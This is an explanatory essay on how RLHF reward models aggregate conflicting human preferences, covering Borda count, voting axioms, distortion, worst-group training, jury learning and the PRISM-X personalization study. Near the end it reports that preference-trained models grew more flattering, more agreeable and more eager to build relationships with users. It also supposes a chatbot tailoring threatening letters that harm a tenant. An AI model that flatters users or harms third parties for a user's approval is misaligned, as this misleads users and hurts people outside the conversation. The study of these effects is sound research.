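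If the developer removes C, A wins with a score 0.2 above B's, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

### A fault or a fair compromise?

Supporters of A can point out that most raters prefer it to B. An answer that everyone considers worse than B shouldn't decide whether A or B wins. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule even when they lose, particularly if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. That defense is weaker here if the same 45 percent want warmth in every answer, because they would lose every time.

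Supporters of B can reply that nobody ranks it last, while 45 percent of raters rank A last. Whether that makes B the better choice depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which rankings don't measure. The next table gives two possibilities, with invented values from 0 to 1 for how much each answer is worth to each group.

| Situation | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
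| Bluntness upsets people | 55% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | 45% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | Average | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Warmth irritates people | 55% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | 45% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | Average | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

B is the better compromise if bluntness upsets people, and A is better if warmth irritates them. The rankings are identical in both situations, so the developer would collect the same labels and train the same reward model.

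### Who chose the candidate answers?

The developer decides which model writes the candidate answers and how many to sample. Suppose the model also writes answer D, which is A with a clumsy sentence added, so everyone ranks it just below A. A beats D every time, so A's total rises to 2.10, while B's rises only to 1.90. Adding D therefore puts A first again.

Near copies are common. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from one model to the same open-ended request, the answers' average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis showing that developers can reweight the comparisons in Bradley–Terry training so that the result meets a formal standard of robustness to copies. Reweighting would address the problem with D, but not with C, because C is a different answer rather than a near copy.

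### What is the general result?

The example follows from a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which each answer beats the others. Borda count is an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

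The theorem holds because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win total equals its actual win total. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the win totals. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves answers for most users but seriously harms students who can't afford college without aid.

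Better analysis of the same comparisons can't always correct this, because the researchers prove that comparisons alone don't contain enough information to rank answers by their average value to people. They also find that the ranking generally does match the average if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as ordinary wavering might. It may not match when people differ much more about some answers than others. Even then, the researchers don't think strong preferences should always prevail, because giving more weight to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

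Borda count also rewards strategic voting. In the three-answer example, the 55 percent who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's total would fall to 0.90, C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a company or campaign trying to influence a public voting site might do it.

### Do other rules meet basic standards?

Voting theorists often judge a rule by axioms, basic requirements that any acceptable result should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the final ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it. In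 the example, that ranking is A, B, C, so the Bradley–Terry order of B, A, C violates the second axiom.

The first axiom holds in the example, since B ranks above C. Ge and colleagues show that it can fail when a reward model calculates each score as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Changing the weight on a feature changes the score of every answer that has it, so one answer's score can't be adjusted alone. The weights that best fit the data may therefore rank two answers in an order that every rater rejects. The researchers designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on counting how many rivals each answer beats, and it never overrules a unanimous preference.

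Their proof treats the features as fixed, but developers normally adjust the whole network during training, so the proof doesn't show how often real reward models break these axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that breaks the axioms less often than a Bradley–Terry model of the same type. But someone who thinks B is the fair compromise has no reason to want majority consistency.

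### How much can training lose?

Another way to judge a rule is by how much good it does on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average value / average value after training

A distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had. The researchers assume that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own, with a number β for how reliably they pick the answer they value more. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

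(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 4, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 98 percent of the time. The formula then gives about 2.07, so even the best rule could leave people with slightly less than half the possible benefit.

In the proof's example, a small minority values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority gets a tiny benefit from every other answer and none from the special one. The group sizes are set so that every comparison ends in a tie. The special answer has a higher average value, but nobody can tell this from the votes, because a vote shows little about how much the voter has at stake.

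Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If the model can move freely away from its starting point, its distortion at β = 4 could be higher than 2.07 but can't exceed about 4.3. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting point, which makes the worst-case distortion grow exponentially with β. That distortion can grow without limit if the developer chooses pairs in certain unbalanced ways. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena ranks models with the same formula and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

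Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative would beat in a vote. In the three-answer example, it would always give A. But if bluntness upsets people, A has an average value of 0.55 and B has 0.89, so the standard method would choose better by giving B. A good worst-case guarantee limits how badly a rule can do, but another rule may still do better in a particular disagreement.

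### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could also aim to help whichever group the model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. An algorithm first sorts annotators into provisional groups, trains a reward model for each group, uses those models to re-sort the annotators, and repeats. The language model is then trained to raise whichever group's reward score is lowest.

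In one of their tests, which used film reviews, a majority of simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Ordinary training with one reward model produced very positive text and ignored conciseness. The researchers also prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the data shrinks.

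This rule rests on the value judgment that a gain for the worst-off group matters more than any gain for the others. If bluntness upsets people, A is worth 0 to its worst-off group and B is worth 0.8 to its own, so B wins. B would still win if only 5 percent of people disliked bluntness, even though A's average value would be 0.95 and B's 0.81. Whether that is fair depends on what the 5 percent stand to lose, since a frightened patient has a stronger claim than someone who dislikes bullet points.

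The method also has to compare satisfaction across groups. Bradley–Terry scores capture only the differences between answers' scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its labels equally well but make that group look better off. The developer has to choose a common starting point for the scores, and that choice can determine which group counts as worst off.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give different groups different answers instead of a single compromise. To test their method, they simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, then measured distortion for six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash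 learning. Training on everyone's choices together raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random service did.

This is useful evidence that an average improvement can hide losses for some groups, although a result about coffee may not apply to medical advice. The researchers also chose groups partly because their tastes differed in a set-aside sample. A developer using the method would have to specify the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to.

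### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed making the choice of voters explicit. A model first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many members come from each group. The system draws matching annotators and combines their predicted votes.

If seven of twelve jurors come from the group that prefers A, A beats B by 7 to 5. If the developer replaces two of those seven with people from the other group, B wins by the same margin. The method doesn't determine which jury is right. Its advantage is that anyone can see which jurors the developer chose and dispute the choice, whereas an ordinary dataset gives the most influence to whoever happened to label the most. Coyne thinks giving a minority group extra weight may be appropriate if annotators supply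 evidence or have authority, but probably not if their job is only to extend the designers' judgment.

The main drawback is that a model predicts the jurors' judgments, and the real people haven't read the answer. The predictions may be wrong, especially if the model has few of a person's past labels and relies mostly on age and gender. The method also needs data that link each label to an individual, which many public datasets lack.

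### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model could also predict how much people's opinions of an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide when people are divided about an answer and narrow when most people find it acceptable.

They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the content of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, 77 percent when it learned only from harmlessness labels, and 53 percent when it learned from both. The lower figure is a sign that something missing from the data is affecting the labels.

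The developer can then judge each answer cautiously, by the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts, and the better of two cautious versions did so for 13.4 percent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The researchers tested only the reward models, so a chatbot trained with them might improve by more or less.

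Judging by the bottom of the range treats disagreement as a danger. That makes sense for a reply that might help someone build a weapon, but less so for a frank answer about religion, which some people will value highly and others will hate. A cautious chatbot might learn to say nothing that anyone could dislike. The spread also doesn't show why judgments differ, since two firmly opposed groups and a crowd of undecided people may produce similar ranges.

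### Scoring accuracy and tone separately

The developer could instead ask separate questions about accuracy and warmth, as Coyne recommends. A and B would both score high for accuracy, and B and C for warmth. Only B would score high on both, so it would win whatever positive weights the developer chose. That result should make the developer suspicious, because 55 percent of raters prefer A. Those raters evidently don't regard warmth as a merit in this answer, or they dislike something that came with it, such as extra length.

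Separate scores therefore show where the disagreement lies. Nobody disputes that A and B are accurate, so the developer can reject C for being vague and treat the choice between the other two as a matter of taste. But even this sensible minimum standard for accuracy affects the choice of tone. A wins if the developer rejects C before fitting the Bradley–Terry model, and B wins if the developer rejects C afterwards.

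Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels judged each quality less well than a model trained on that quality alone. The harmlessness model scored the harmful reply higher on 3.7 percent of the trick prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The helpfulness model judged helpfulness with 72.6 percent accuracy, but it scored the harmful reply higher on 52.4 percent of the trick prompts. The combined model fell in between on both measures. With two separate models, a developer could first rule out harmful answers and then choose the most helpful of the rest. This requires more labels and a record of which question each rater answered. Raters may also let one quality influence their judgment of another, as crowdworkers did when they missed more errors in assertive answers.

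### Giving each person a different answer

Personalization seems to remove the need for a compromise, because the developer could give A to the people who prefer it and B to everyone else. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. Each type values its preferred answer at 1 and the other type's at 0. A policy that treats all users the same averages 0.5, while one that gives each type its preferred answer averages 1.

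Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested how much of this benefit real people notice. In September 2025 they brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM project, who lived in 52 countries and had rated chatbot answers about two years earlier. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters.
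- The pooled model was the same Llama model after training on all PRISM participants' preferences together.
- The personalized model also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's past ratings.
- The prompted model received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics or on a summary of their past conversations and preferences. Some participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and others a 70-billion-parameter one.

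Participants talked to all four models side by side about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best opening reply, continued each conversation, and then ranked and rated the models. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they were not charged.

| Model | Best opening reply | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with base |
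|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's preferences produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalization added only 1.5 points, a difference that was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. People with different tastes evidently agree on a lot, at least when they compare small models. The pooled model may also have been partly personalized already, because a user's question is a clue to the kind of answer they want.

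The poor result for written descriptions fits the weak link between people's stated priorities and their scores. But the prompted models wrote the shortest opening replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After the researchers accounted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the personalized model kept a significant one. The prompts were simple and the models small, so these results are weak evidence against the memory features in leading chatbots.

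Training also had less welcome effects. Another language model, which scored the conversations from 1 to 10, rated the two trained models 0.50 points higher for flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher for trying to build a personal relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both, even when length was equal. In longer conversations, a flattering reply tended to precede a more flattering message from the user, and the reverse. The experiment lasted under an hour on average, so it can't show whether people would still want such a companion after a year.

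### Can simulated users test personalization?

Researchers often test personalization on language models that play users, because real participants are expensive. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the profile that person had written. In one condition it ranked the participant's real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

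| | Real participants | GPT-4o ranking the real conversations | GPT-4o ranking its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the participant's favorite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Guessing would identify the favorite 25 percent of the time. The 68.8 percent is how often participants ranked first the model they had rated highest in the same session. It would probably have been lower if they had answered on different days, but the simulated users were still far behind.

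The simulated users were much better at reproducing average preferences. Their overall preferences correlated with those of real users at 0.98 or higher, though this is an easy test with only four models to compare. When GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it also put the pooled model ahead of the personalized one. Simulated users might therefore help a developer discard a clearly worse model, but they can't show whether personalization works for a particular person.

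Simulated users favored standard policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. The difference in variety was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real participants' conversations varied most but simulated ones were much alike. A developer who relied on simulations for this topic would miss much of the variety that personalization is meant to serve.

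### What personalization can't settle

PRISM-X participants judged only their own conversations, but what a chatbot writes often affects other people. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, and the chatbot has learned that this landlord likes exaggerated legal threats. Personalization makes the letter better by the landlord's standards but worse for the tenant, who never rates it. To prevent this, the developer has to set a limit that applies to every user. People will disagree about that limit just as they disagreed about the answers, so someone must again decide whose views count and how to combine them.

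Some outputs also have to be the same for everyone. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft a public notice about an outbreak can't publish a blunt version for some readers and a warm one for others. Facts also limit how far an answer can be tailored to its reader. The patient with the worrying test result may reasonably choose between A and B, but if the result calls for urgent treatment, both versions have to make that clear, even to someone whose past ratings show that they prefer not to hear bad news.

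Users may also object to how a developer learns their tastes. PRISM-X participants rated methods that rely on explicit feedback, such as scoring answers, at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits at 53. But giving explicit feedback takes effort, and a new user hasn't given any. The personalized model in PRISM-X has a generic setting for new users, learned from everyone else's preferences, so the first answers they receive still depend on how the developer combined other people's labels.
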